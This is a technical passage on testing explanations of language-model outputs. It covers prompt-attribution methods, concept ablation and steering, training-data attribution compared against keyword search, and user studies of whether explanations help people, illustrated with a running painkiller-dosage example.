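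For DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, the curve tracked the mean log probability of the original answer. Flan-UL2, with 20 billion parameters, and Llama-3-8B returned only text, so the researchers used the summarization-model scalarizer, which PartitionSHAP also uses. They let PartitionSHAP run the model at least as many times as MExGen did.

| Task and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-SHAP |
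|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 |

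All three MExGen scorers beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. The exception was Flan-UL2 on CNN/DailyMail, where they were still ahead for the first 5% of tokens. With Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD, they led only until 8% to 13% of the tokens had been removed. MExGen is therefore better at finding the few most important pieces, which is what matters for highlighting, but PartitionSHAP sometimes catches up further down the ranking.

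Leave-one-out achieves most of the lead in six of the seven rows. This suggests that the lead comes mainly from what the three scorers share, such as using sentences and phrases as units, and less from the more elaborate formulas.

However, a test that removes text favors methods that score by removing text. The first point on the curve is the drop after deleting one unit. Leave-one-out measures this drop directly, while gradient and attention methods have to predict it.

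The same concern applies to a comparison with Captum's version of LIME, which the researchers could run only for DistilBART on XSUM. C-LIME was clearly better when both methods used the same units and the same number of runs. But C-LIME learns from prompts with at most three units missing, which are similar to those at the start of the curve, while LIME learns from prompts that may be mostly empty.

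The researchers partly addressed this by using different scalarizers for scoring and testing. C-LIME with BERTScore still beat PartitionSHAP when the curve tracked log probability. This removes the advantage of using the same measure for scoring and testing, but both still change the prompt in the same way. The results are good evidence that MExGen predicts the effect of deleting text, but weaker evidence about how the model used the complete prompt.

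The paper also warns that a developer could manipulate such explanations, for instance by choosing altered prompts that conceal unwanted behavior. It suggests that a separate party choose the prompts and be allowed many queries. An outside auditor could use MExGen this way even on a commercial model that returns only text.

### The model's own explanation as a competitor

Asking the model which sentences mattered takes one run instead of dozens or hundreds. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* tested this with Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Each model received an article with numbered units and the summary it had written, and had to list the most important units in order, up to 30% of the total. This was easier than MExGen's task because it didn't require scores.

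| Articles | Model | Scalarizer | C-LIME | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite-3.3 | Log probability | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite-3.3 | BARTScore | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Granite-3.3 | Log probability | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Granite-3.3 | BARTScore | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| CNN/DailyMail | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 14.1 | 13.5 |

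C-LIME won every time, but DeepSeek-V3's ranking of the CNN/DailyMail articles came close and tied with leave-one-out. Newer models may well do better.

Even a very good ranking wouldn't prove that the model has access to its own reasons. Anyone who reads an article and its summary can guess which sentences the summary draws on. Asking a different model to rank the units would be a useful control. If it did equally well, an outside reader could work out everything in the first model's ranking. In the painkiller example, a reader would probably connect "8" with the 4,000 mg warning whether or not the model had done the division.

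Explanations written as free text need other tests because they don't highlight parts of the input that researchers can delete. In one test, researchers insert a word into the input. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention that word. Critics say this measures only whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other. For step-by-step reasoning, researchers alter the written steps, or train the model to forget the knowledge in a step, and check whether the answer changes.

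Sun examined whether such tests agree by sampling several chains of reasoning, using one metric to pick the most and least faithful, training the model to prefer the most faithful, and then applying the other metrics. The experiment covered three models, two question-answering datasets and six metrics. Improvements on one metric that alters the text usually did not carry over to the others. Training toward the metric that makes the model forget gave more consistent gains, but later research found that forgetting irrelevant or shuffled text can also change that metric substantially. Calling an explanation faithful therefore means little without saying which test was used.

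### Two frameworks for highlights

Sun's thesis contains two frameworks for testing highlights, and different methods do better in each. One compares single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases, where each pair links two parts of the input, such as a claim and the evidence for it. It tests these highlights on BERT and BART, two small models from 2018 and 2019, and scores them using Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients. Because pairs of phrases contain more words, the framework removes the same number of words for each type of highlight.

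Single words had the highest comprehensiveness in 7 of 12 comparisons and pairs of words in the other 5. Pairs of phrases did better on sufficiency. Phrases include words that add little to the prediction, so removing phrases is a less efficient way to change the answer, but they probably give the model more coherent input when nothing else is left. Word pairs from integrated gradients mostly had lower comprehensiveness than randomly chosen words. The best technique for single words was attention for BERT and Shapley values for BART.

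The other framework, from *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025), constructs cases where the source of the answer is known. In one example, a model has learned that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport, but the prompt contains a passage that places them in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so the explanation should highlight that passage. Other cases contain an irrelevant passage, two passages that contradict what the model learned, or one passage of each kind.

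To test whether highlights distinguish the passage from memory, the framework compares how highly they rank the passage's words in the two situations:

margin = average rank when the model answers from memory − average rank when it answers from the passage

If the passage's words have an average rank of 9 when the model ignores the passage and 4 when the model uses it, the margin is 5. A margin of zero would mean that the highlight does not indicate whether the model used the passage.

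Sun and colleagues tested four methods on five language models and four datasets. Their own method, MechLight, performed best in all scenarios. It identifies an attention head that matters for using the passage and turns that head's attention into highlights. Integrated gradients and single-token removal were strongly biased toward the passage nearer the question. MechLight and ordinary attention favored the earlier passage. All four methods became less accurate as the passages grew longer, and integrated gradients and ordinary attention performed poorly in most scenarios.

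This is a valuable check on removal tests because it doesn't require a damaged prompt. Sun reports that highlights can do well on faithfulness tests and still be poor guides to whether the model used the passage. But the framework covers only answers that appear word for word in the passage, so it tests copying. That suits MechLight, but it is of little use for a number the model may have calculated.

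A developer could adapt the idea to the painkiller example by changing the liver warning from 4,000 mg to 3,500 mg. If the answer changes from "8" to "7", the model very probably used the warning's figure to calculate the answer, because 3,500 divided by 500 is 7. A faithful explanation of the new answer would have to include the warning.

### Switching concepts off and on

If, according to an explanation, the concept "4,000 mg a day" contributes 1.8 to the lead of "8" over "6", setting the concept's activation to zero should reduce the lead by about 1.8. This test is called ablation. If the lead falls by only 0.2, there are several possible reasons, which the developer can tell apart with further tests.

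Another feature may have acted as a backup, taking over when the first was ablated. If so, ablating both should have a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone.

A gradient score estimates the effect of a small change, so extrapolating it to a large one may not work. If reducing the activation by 10% lowers the lead by 0.18, the score was accurate for small changes and wrong only for complete removal.

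An explanation may fail a test because it doesn't match the model. An attribution graph describes a modified copy of the model, so it may fail even when the change being tested is small. A probe may have found information that the model represents but doesn't use.

A large effect can be misleading too, because zeroing a feature may produce a hidden state unlike any the model normally computes. The developer should also ablate random features with similar activations. If that disrupts the answer just as much, the effect isn't specific to the concept. Validity, one of the five conditions for Steerling-8B, is meant to exclude this problem.

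A feature's name can be wrong even when a prediction based on it is correct. If ablating the feature named "4,000 mg a day" also makes the model less likely to say that a spider has 8 legs, the feature probably represents the number 8. Testing the name requires both prompts where the concept should matter and prompts where it shouldn't.

Steering reverses ablation by adding a concept and checking whether the output changes in the way the concept's name suggests. Ablation roughly corresponds to comprehensiveness, and steering to sufficiency. The features that Shu and colleagues ranked highest did much better in ablation than in steering.

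If steering fails, that doesn't prove the concept is irrelevant, since the same push has little effect on words that the context makes very unlikely. Success isn't conclusive either, because a strong push toward the output vectors of medical words will produce medical words whether or not the model normally uses that direction.

Some tests can't fail, such as zeroing a concept in Steerling-8B's last step. This always changes the logit by exactly the concept's score, so the result only confirms the arithmetic.

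### Retraining on part of the data

The most direct test of a data attribution is to remove the top-ranked documents, retrain the model, and see whether the output becomes less likely. A fair test also compares this with removing the same number of documents at random, and repeats both with different random seeds. Otherwise, the change may come from having less data or from chance.

The linear datamodeling score tests the attribution scores of all the documents instead of just the top of the list. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the procedure:

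1. Draw many random subsets of the training data and train a model on each.
2. For each subset, predict the output by adding up the scores of the documents in it.
3. Measure the actual output of each model.
4. Compute the rank correlation between predictions and measurements, and average it over many test outputs.

Suppose four leaflets have scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 for the answer "8". The scores sum to 0.8 for a model trained on the first two leaflets, 0.3 for one trained on the first and last, and −0.1 for one trained on the last two. If the models' actual log probabilities of "8" are −0.4, −0.9 and −0.7 respectively, the method ranks the first model correctly but swaps the other two, and the rank correlation is 0.5.

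The correlations reported earlier for retrained models, such as 0.39 for EK-FAC on GPT-2 small and 0.98 for MAGIC, are scores of this kind. Others are much lower. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) trained 100 copies of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model on random halves of a fine-tuning set. Its Hessian-free method scored 0.11 at best, after a wide search over settings. A developer without 100 retrained models to compare against couldn't choose the settings this way.

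A low score can result from randomness in training rather than a poor attribution method. If two training runs on the same subset give different outputs, no attribution can predict both exactly. For an ordinary correlation, the highest possible score is the square root of the correlation between repeated runs. If that correlation is 0.25, even a perfect estimate of each document's average effect would score about 0.5.

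The score also misses some joint effects. Suppose ten leaflets state the same limit and any one of them is enough to teach it. A random half of the data leaves out all ten only about once in 1,000 times, so the models will nearly always have learned the limit. The test therefore can't show what would happen without the whole group, but deliberately deleting all ten leaflets would.

### Where keyword search wins

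Some benchmarks test whether a method finds documents that are known to have taught the model a fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so the model could only have learned them from the documents that stated them. One task taught the model that a made-up function always returns a certain value, and another taught it made-up rules, such as sending a vehicle to a particular queue if it has stalled. The test questions used wording that didn't appear in the training documents.

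Keyword search with BM25 did well throughout, but gradient methods mostly did not. When only one document stated each function, TRAK, which uses compressed gradients with a curvature correction, found the right document about 90% of the time, and EK-FAC found it 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them and EK-FAC found 45%. TRAK's success rate fell to nearly zero when documents were added that resembled the question but concerned another function. On the routing rules, no gradient method found more than 32% of the relevant documents. Searching by similar hidden states also worked poorly.

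Keyword search had an easy task, since a made-up function name appears only in documents about that function. Still, the gradient methods should have found these documents too, and the paper identifies one reason they didn't. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the gradient of the ordinary loss is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)])

When p is 0.99, the factor (1 − p) is 0.01, so the token that states the fact has almost no gradient because the model has learned the fact well. Using the log-odds on the right-hand side removes this factor. In one case, this moved the correct document from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12. Combining the change with a score that counts only each document's most influential tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

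Retraining supports the correction. On a separate benchmark of facts, the researchers removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model with eight random seeds. With the correction, removing the largest number of documents lowered factual accuracy by 40% instead of 8% for TRAK, 23% instead of 7% for plain gradient similarity, and 46% instead of 30% for EK-FAC. The last two also used the top-token score. This is the better evidence because it shows that the corrected methods found documents the model depended on, not just documents that state the answer.

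The correction is a little surprising, because the model was trained on the ordinary loss and the influence formula requires that loss's gradient. A likely explanation is that the token had a large gradient early in training, before the model had learned the fact. A method that uses only the finished model misses that earlier effect, and using the log-odds partly restores it.

Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical pattern from the training data, then trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and measured how many of the ten sentences ranked highest by each influence method had the pattern. With the largest corpus, the best method reached 86% for phrases like "there are few cars", about 51% for two other patterns, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For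 facts, the figure was at most 35%.

BM25, a keyword search method, scored 100% on reflexives. The two sentences being compared differed only in a word such as "himself" or "herself", so BM25 only had to find other sentences with the right word. It tied with the best influence method on one other pattern and did worse on the rest, including facts. Among the influence methods, K-FAC was best for grammar and TrackStar was best for facts, while gradient similarity was the weakest overall.

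These percentages measure the recovery of a particular kind of evidence, not of all influential text, so a low percentage is a reason to inspect the results but doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong.

In the further-training test by Berdoz and colleagues, BM25 beat TrackStar for every number of passages they tried, on both Wikipedia and literature. With a single Wikipedia passage, BM25 also beat DABGO, changing the probability of the output by 159% compared with DABGO's 134%. They retrained only the literature model, so the retraining experiment doesn't show which method found the more influential Wikipedia passages.

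BM25 takes so little computation that any proposed influence method should have to beat it. In the painkiller example, BM25 would find leaflets that mention acetaminophen and 8 tablets. The extra computation of a gradient method would be worthwhile if removing its top documents and retraining the model changed the answer more than doing the same with BM25's top documents.

### Explanations that contradict each other

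Two explanations of the same answer can disagree because the method is unstable or because they explain different models, and these cases need to be distinguished. If a method gives different rankings for the same model, prompt and answer, at least one ranking is wrong. But if two models give the same answer for different reasons, both explanations may be right.

Methods that use random changes to the prompt give different results from run to run. Suppose a program makes 32 altered prompts and compares the average output of the 16 that contain a sentence with that of the 16 that don't. If the output varies with a standard deviation of 1 for other reasons, the standard error of the difference is √(1/16 + 1/16), or about 0.35. A sentence with a true effect of 0.3 could easily rank below one with no effect. With 512 altered prompts, the standard error would be about 0.09. Regression can also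 reduce the noise by accounting for the other sentences. The simplest check is to run the method several times and see whether the same sentences rank highest.

A repeatable ranking can still be wrong. Repeating the test doesn't remove the position bias that Sun and colleagues found, because the same method favors the same end of the prompt every time, so they tested each pair of passages in both orders. A developer can likewise reorder the sections of a label. If the answer stays the same but the highlight moves to whatever text now comes first, the highlight probably reflects position.

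Models can make identical predictions on every training example and still rely on different inputs. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value in the training data. One model computes 2x₁, another 2x₂ and a third x₁ + x₂. All three fit the data equally well, but the first depends only on x₁, the second only on x₂, and the third equally on both. Likewise, if leaflets always mention "24 hours" together with "maximum dose", two versions of a language model may rely on different phrases. Researchers call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect.

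Such disagreement limits how the explanations can be used, but it isn't evidence against them. An explanation of "8" from last month's model may not hold for this month's, even if both give the same answer. Disagreement also matters when tracing outputs to training data, because each retrained model is one of many possible results. Sindlinger and colleagues trained and attributed with one random seed because of the cost, so it is unclear how much their percentages would vary with other seeds.

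The same distinction applies to concepts from a sparse autoencoder. It counts against the explanation if a concept doesn't recur with another dictionary for the same model, but its absence from another model may just reflect a difference between the models.

### Testing all the levels together

Suppose we explain the output "8" by claiming that the model learned a concept from British leaflets, that the liver warning activated this concept, and that the concept produced "8". Each attribution could pass its own test even if the explanation as a whole is wrong. For example, the warning and the concept might both make "8" more likely, but through separate paths.

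To test the link between the prompt and the concept, the developer can remove them separately and together. Suppose the lead of "8" over "6" is as follows:

| | Concept active | Concept switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Warning present | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Warning removed | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Removing the warning lowers the lead by 1.8 when the concept is active, but by only 0.1 when the concept is switched off. The warning's effect therefore depends almost entirely on the concept, which matches the explanation. If the bottom-right figure were −1.9, removing the warning would lower the lead by 1.8 in both columns, and the warning and the concept would be acting independently. The concept's activation should also fall when the warning is removed. Otherwise the concept may just be a condition the warning needs to have an effect.

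Testing the link to the training data requires a second model, trained without the leaflets. If the link is real, then on the same label the concept should be less active, the lead of "8" should be smaller, and switching off the concept should have less effect. A third model, trained without the same number of unrelated documents, would show how much of the change comes from losing data in general.

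Existing studies cover parts of this test. Kowal and colleagues removed the training examples that contributed most to an "evil" direction, and the retrained models behaved less badly. They used a concept to choose the data, but the outcome they measured was behavior. Bhalla and colleagues used preference data to predict which features would become more active in a model's responses, then compared the predictions with the trained model. This tests the link between data and concepts across a whole dataset, but doesn't trace a single answer back to a line of the prompt. The framework from Sun and colleagues tests whether a highlight distinguishes the prompt from the model's memory, but doesn't identify which documents created that memory.

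Madsen and colleagues describe a different loop for Steerling-8B, in which a user diagnoses an output through its concepts or the prompt, retrieves similar training text, and corrects the behavior by steering. Successful steering supports the concept attribution, but it doesn't test the retrieved text's influence on the model, because steering can work even if the text had none.

The same concept can be hard to recognize after retraining because its direction may have moved. A new sparse autoencoder might split the concept in two, making it look weaker even if the model had barely changed. Steerling-8B's fixed list of named concepts would avoid this problem. For other models, the developer could train a new probe on the same labeled texts after each retraining.

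Training an 8-billion-parameter model several times would be very expensive, but a researcher could run a first test by fine-tuning a small model on invented dose limits, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* did with invented functions, and then giving it a label with a different limit. The researcher would know which documents taught the model its limit, and could tell from the answer whether the model had used that limit or the label's. They could then check whether the three attributions identify the right source, and whether removing what each one identifies changes the answer and the other two attributions as predicted.

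## Testing whether explanations help people

The tests so far compare an explanation with the model. An explanation can pass all of them and still be useless to a patient who wants to know how many caplets to take. Studies with people measure whether an explanation seems right to them, whether it lets them predict what the model will do, and whether it leads to better decisions.

Suppose the leaflet program explains the answer "8" as the 4,000 mg in the liver warning divided by 500 mg per caplet. A patient who acts on this explanation takes two caplets more than the label allows, and without it might have read the dosing line. The explanation still seems right, because the warning is on the label and the division is correct. It may even be faithful, if the model did the division. It also helps with prediction, since a patient who sees a label with a warning at 3,500 mg can guess that the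 model will answer "7".

Researchers usually measure the first quality with ratings. To measure the second, they hide the model's answer and ask people to guess it with and without the explanation. In Yin and Neubig's experiment with graduate students, even the best explanations improved people's guesses only slightly.

Judging people's decisions requires measuring both how often they follow the model when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong, which is known as over-reliance. A single accuracy figure can hide over-reliance. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, people accept 70% of all answers, and a persuasive explanation raises this to 90% for right and wrong answers alike. People now make 58 sound decisions instead of 54, counting accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, but they also accept 36 wrong answers instead of 28.

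### Which highlights practitioners prefer

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* includes a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company. They read news articles with summaries by DistilBART and compared pairs of colored highlights for the same article. For each pair, they chose the one that better explained how the model had written the summary, and the one they preferred.

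In one comparison, participants judged highlights based on two scalarizers, BERTScore and log probability. They thought the BERTScore highlights explained the summary better in 57% of choices, against 35% for log probability, and they preferred BERTScore by 64% to 31%. The automated tests, however, had favored log probability.

People's ranking of attribution methods also differed from the results of the automated tests. The table compares their ranking with the areas under the perturbation curve for the same model and dataset.

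| Method | Automated score | People's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| L-SHAP | 13.8 | Third |
| C-LIME | 13.6 | First |
| PartitionSHAP | 9.4 | Second |

Only the difference between C-LIME and L-SHAP was statistically significant. Still, the method with the highest automated score came last in the survey, and participants did not clearly distinguish C-LIME from PartitionSHAP, which had scored much lower in the automated test. The survey used only ten articles, compared with 1,000 in the automated test, so some of the disagreement may come from which articles were chosen.

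The researchers conclude that the survey agrees with the automated evaluation, but this seems too strong. Participants saw an article and a summary but not what the model would have written without the highlighted text, so they could judge only whether the highlights looked like a sensible source for the summary. Highlights based on BERTScore may look more sensible without being more faithful. The researchers acknowledge that they measured perception, not fidelity. For the same reason, the survey can't support their suggestion that an explainer may work just as well without the model's probabilities.

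### Evidence and explanations in fact-checking

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested decisions as well as ratings in *Show me the evidence*. They recruited 208 people online and showed each person eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave a true-or-false verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two short evidence documents and had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

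The researchers divided participants into three groups. One received explanations that summarized or quoted the evidence for the verdict. Another received explanations of the model's certainty. To produce these, a program first found passages in the claim and the evidence that agreed or conflicted, and the model then described how they affected its certainty. The control group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

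Half of the verdicts were wrong, so the results show both kinds of reliance.

| | Certainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a correct verdict | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Followed a wrong verdict | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Rated helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

Participants rated both kinds of explanation significantly more helpful than the control text, but neither kind significantly changed how often they followed a wrong verdict. The share of sound decisions, meaning those that followed a correct verdict or declined a wrong one, was similar across the three groups, at 69.6%, 68.3% and 68.7%. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, but could have missed a small one.

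The explanations of certainty were meant to reduce over-reliance. They may not have done so partly because some were hard to follow. For the windmill claim, the explanation listed a match between "expended to" in the evidence and "invested in building" in the claim as a reason for less certainty. Some participants found such text contradictory.

The certainty percentage also influenced people, who followed 62.6% of verdicts when it was high and 46.5% when it was low. This did not help them in this experiment because the researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones.

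Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other information. The explanation came second at 51.8%, followed by the verdict at 41.1%. Participants favored the evidence even though the researchers had changed the task to draw attention to the model. In a pilot with five people, participants had to decide whether each claim was true, and some read only the evidence. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the model's verdict and added the time limit.

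People also opened the evidence much more often than in earlier research. Warren and colleagues cite studies in which 10% to 28% of people opened linked sources, and a rate of about 7% for health questions. In their study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Placing the documents on the same screen probably helped. A leaflet program could likewise show the dosing section of the label next to its answer instead of linking to the whole leaflet.

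The study doesn't show how much the evidence reduced over-reliance, because all three groups had access to it. In a further analysis in Sun's thesis, which reprints the study, people followed the verdict 50% of the time when they reported using the evidence and 64% when they didn't. But people chose when to use the evidence, so they may have turned to it because they already doubted the verdict. The figures also combine correct and wrong verdicts, so lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

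Evidence can also mislead people. The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to guess source quality from the text, and gave more credit to documents with statistics. On the painkiller label, "4,000 mg" is a precise figure from a reliable source, but it doesn't answer the patient's question.

This matters for highlights because they direct people to particular evidence. Warren and colleagues report that earlier studies found highlighting important words did little to help people judge claims, but could lead them to accept demonstrably wrong advice. They also describe an alternative that presents evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one. Contrastive attribution could supply some of this evidence. For example, the program could show that the liver warning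 favored "8" and the dosing line favored "6", and let the patient compare them.

### Do people recognize the concepts?

A concept attribution doesn't help a person who can't tell what the concept's name refers to. Madsen and colleagues tested the names in Atlas, the concept library for Steerling-8B, because a language model wrote them and might have given fluent names to meaningless clusters.

For each concept, they listed the words most strongly associated with it, using the ratio

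lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

Here P(w | c) is the probability of word w in text labeled with concept c, and P(w) is its probability in all text. If "caplet" has a probability of 0.02 in text about medication dosage and 0.0001 overall, its lift is 200. The researchers left out very rare words, which can get a high lift by chance.

In the first phase, nine people saw word lists for 100 concepts from all the main branches of the library. They named each list they saw and rated from 1 to 5 whether its words formed a recognizable concept. The average rating was 3.52, with 55% of ratings at 4 or 5 and 17% at 1 or 2. Agreement was moderate, and the annotators were unanimous on whether the list was coherent for about half of the concepts.

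In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts. They didn't know where the names came from and never rated their own.

| Name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| From Atlas | 3.98 |
| Written by a person in the first phase | 3.50 |
| From a concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| From a nearby concept in the library's subject hierarchy | 2.08 |

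The low scores for the last two rows show that participants didn't accept every plausible name. The advantage of the Atlas names over human ones was also larger for coherent word lists (about 0.5 points) than for incoherent ones (about 0.2). If the language model had written attractive names regardless of the evidence, its advantage should not have depended much on the words' coherence.

Madsen and colleagues caution that this supports their way of naming concepts but doesn't show that each name is accurate. The 34 concepts in the second phase are about 0.1% of the library. Some lists were noisy, some subjects required expertise the annotators may not have had, and the annotators judged the names against isolated words instead of the original documents.

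A larger limitation of this test is that the word lists came from text that Atlas had labeled, not from Steerling-8B's activations. People may agree that "medication dosage" is a good name for a group of leaflets, but the model's variable of that name also raises the probability of "8" relative to "6". The study therefore shows that people can understand many of the names, but not that the names let them predict the model's behavior or correct its mistakes.

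### Three kinds of analysis in one interface

ELIA, a web application by Eidt and Feldhus, gives users several views of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. One page colors the words of the prompt by their effect on each output token and retrieves similar training documents. A second compares the prompt's hidden state with the average hidden states for tasks such as translation or naming capitals. A third draws a graph of the features that lead from the prompt to the output, similar to an attribution graph. A separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, generates a plain-language summary from the charts and the underlying numbers.

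Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA with 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. Participants spent about an hour using the application, which included answering three multiple-choice questions per page. Novices answered 95% correctly, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant. Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the summaries helped novices catch up.

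The evidence for that is weak. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the test would probably have missed a moderate advantage for experienced users. Nearly everyone answered nearly every question correctly, which left little room for differences. The questions tested whether students understood the pages, not whether they could predict OLMo's answers or decide when to rely on them. Eidt and Feldhus report no comparison with students who used ELIA without the summaries, and no separate result for the similar training documents.

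The ratings and interviews are more informative. The page with colored words got the lowest ratings, and the heatmap's median score for ease of use was 3 out of 5. Students preferred charts they could explore, such as a three-dimensional map of tasks. The full feature graph overwhelmed many of them, and they often relied on the person running the study for context.

### How much detail people can use

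Finer units don't automatically make an explanation more useful. In the MExGen survey, participants favored highlights that split the top sentences into phrases in 56.2% of choices and whole sentences in 43.8%, but the difference was not significant. The best unit probably depends on the task. A developer investigating the wrong dose wants to know that the figure "4,000 mg" mattered, while a patient needs the whole sentence to see that the figure is the threshold for liver damage and not the recommended dose.

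Extra explanations can also distract people from more useful material. In the fact-checking study, people given explanations were much less likely to open all the evidence. This did no measurable harm, perhaps because the explanations quoted the evidence, but a patient who reads about an internal concept may pay less attention to the label. It makes sense to show the prompt attribution first and let users open the other two explanations if they need them.

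ELIA's study wasn't designed to test whether three kinds of attribution help people more than one. An experiment could test this by giving developers small models with known faults, such as an invented dose limit. Some developers would see only the prompt scores, while others would also see concepts and training documents. Researchers would then compare how often each group chose the right repair. For some faults, prompt scores alone should be enough, and the extra material could lead developers away from the right repair.

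### When a summary claims more than the scores

Written summaries make scores easier to read, but they can include causes and purposes that nobody measured. ELIA has an automatic check meant to prevent this. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lists the claims in its own summary, and the program compares them with the data. The same model judges whether non-numerical claims are plausible, subject to fixed rules. The check approved about 89% of the claims about prompt scores and 96% of those about feature graphs.

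Some approved claims go well beyond the data. For the prompt "The capital of France is", one summary included the claim that the word "of" helped to connect "capital" with "France" and ensured that the model answered "Paris". The check marked this as verified because the word's average score was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. That shows only that "of" had a fairly high score, not that it connected anything or that the answer would have been different without it.

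The claim that early layers encode the basic elements of the text passed the check for feature graphs because it matched a "well-established general principle" about language models. It would have passed whatever this model's early layers were doing. Feature graphs may therefore have a higher approval rate partly because their check is easier to pass.

Even an explanation's label can mislead users. ELIA calls its search for training documents "Influence Tracing", although the search only finds text similar to the prompt. A user who sees a British leaflet under that heading could easily conclude that the leaflet caused the answer.

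A safer summary would state the measurement. For the painkiller, it could say that removing the liver warning reduces the lead of "8" over "6" by 2.1 logits, and that the label's dosing line gives a limit of 6 caplets. It should not say that the model divided 4,000 by 500 unless someone has tested that by changing the figure in the warning.
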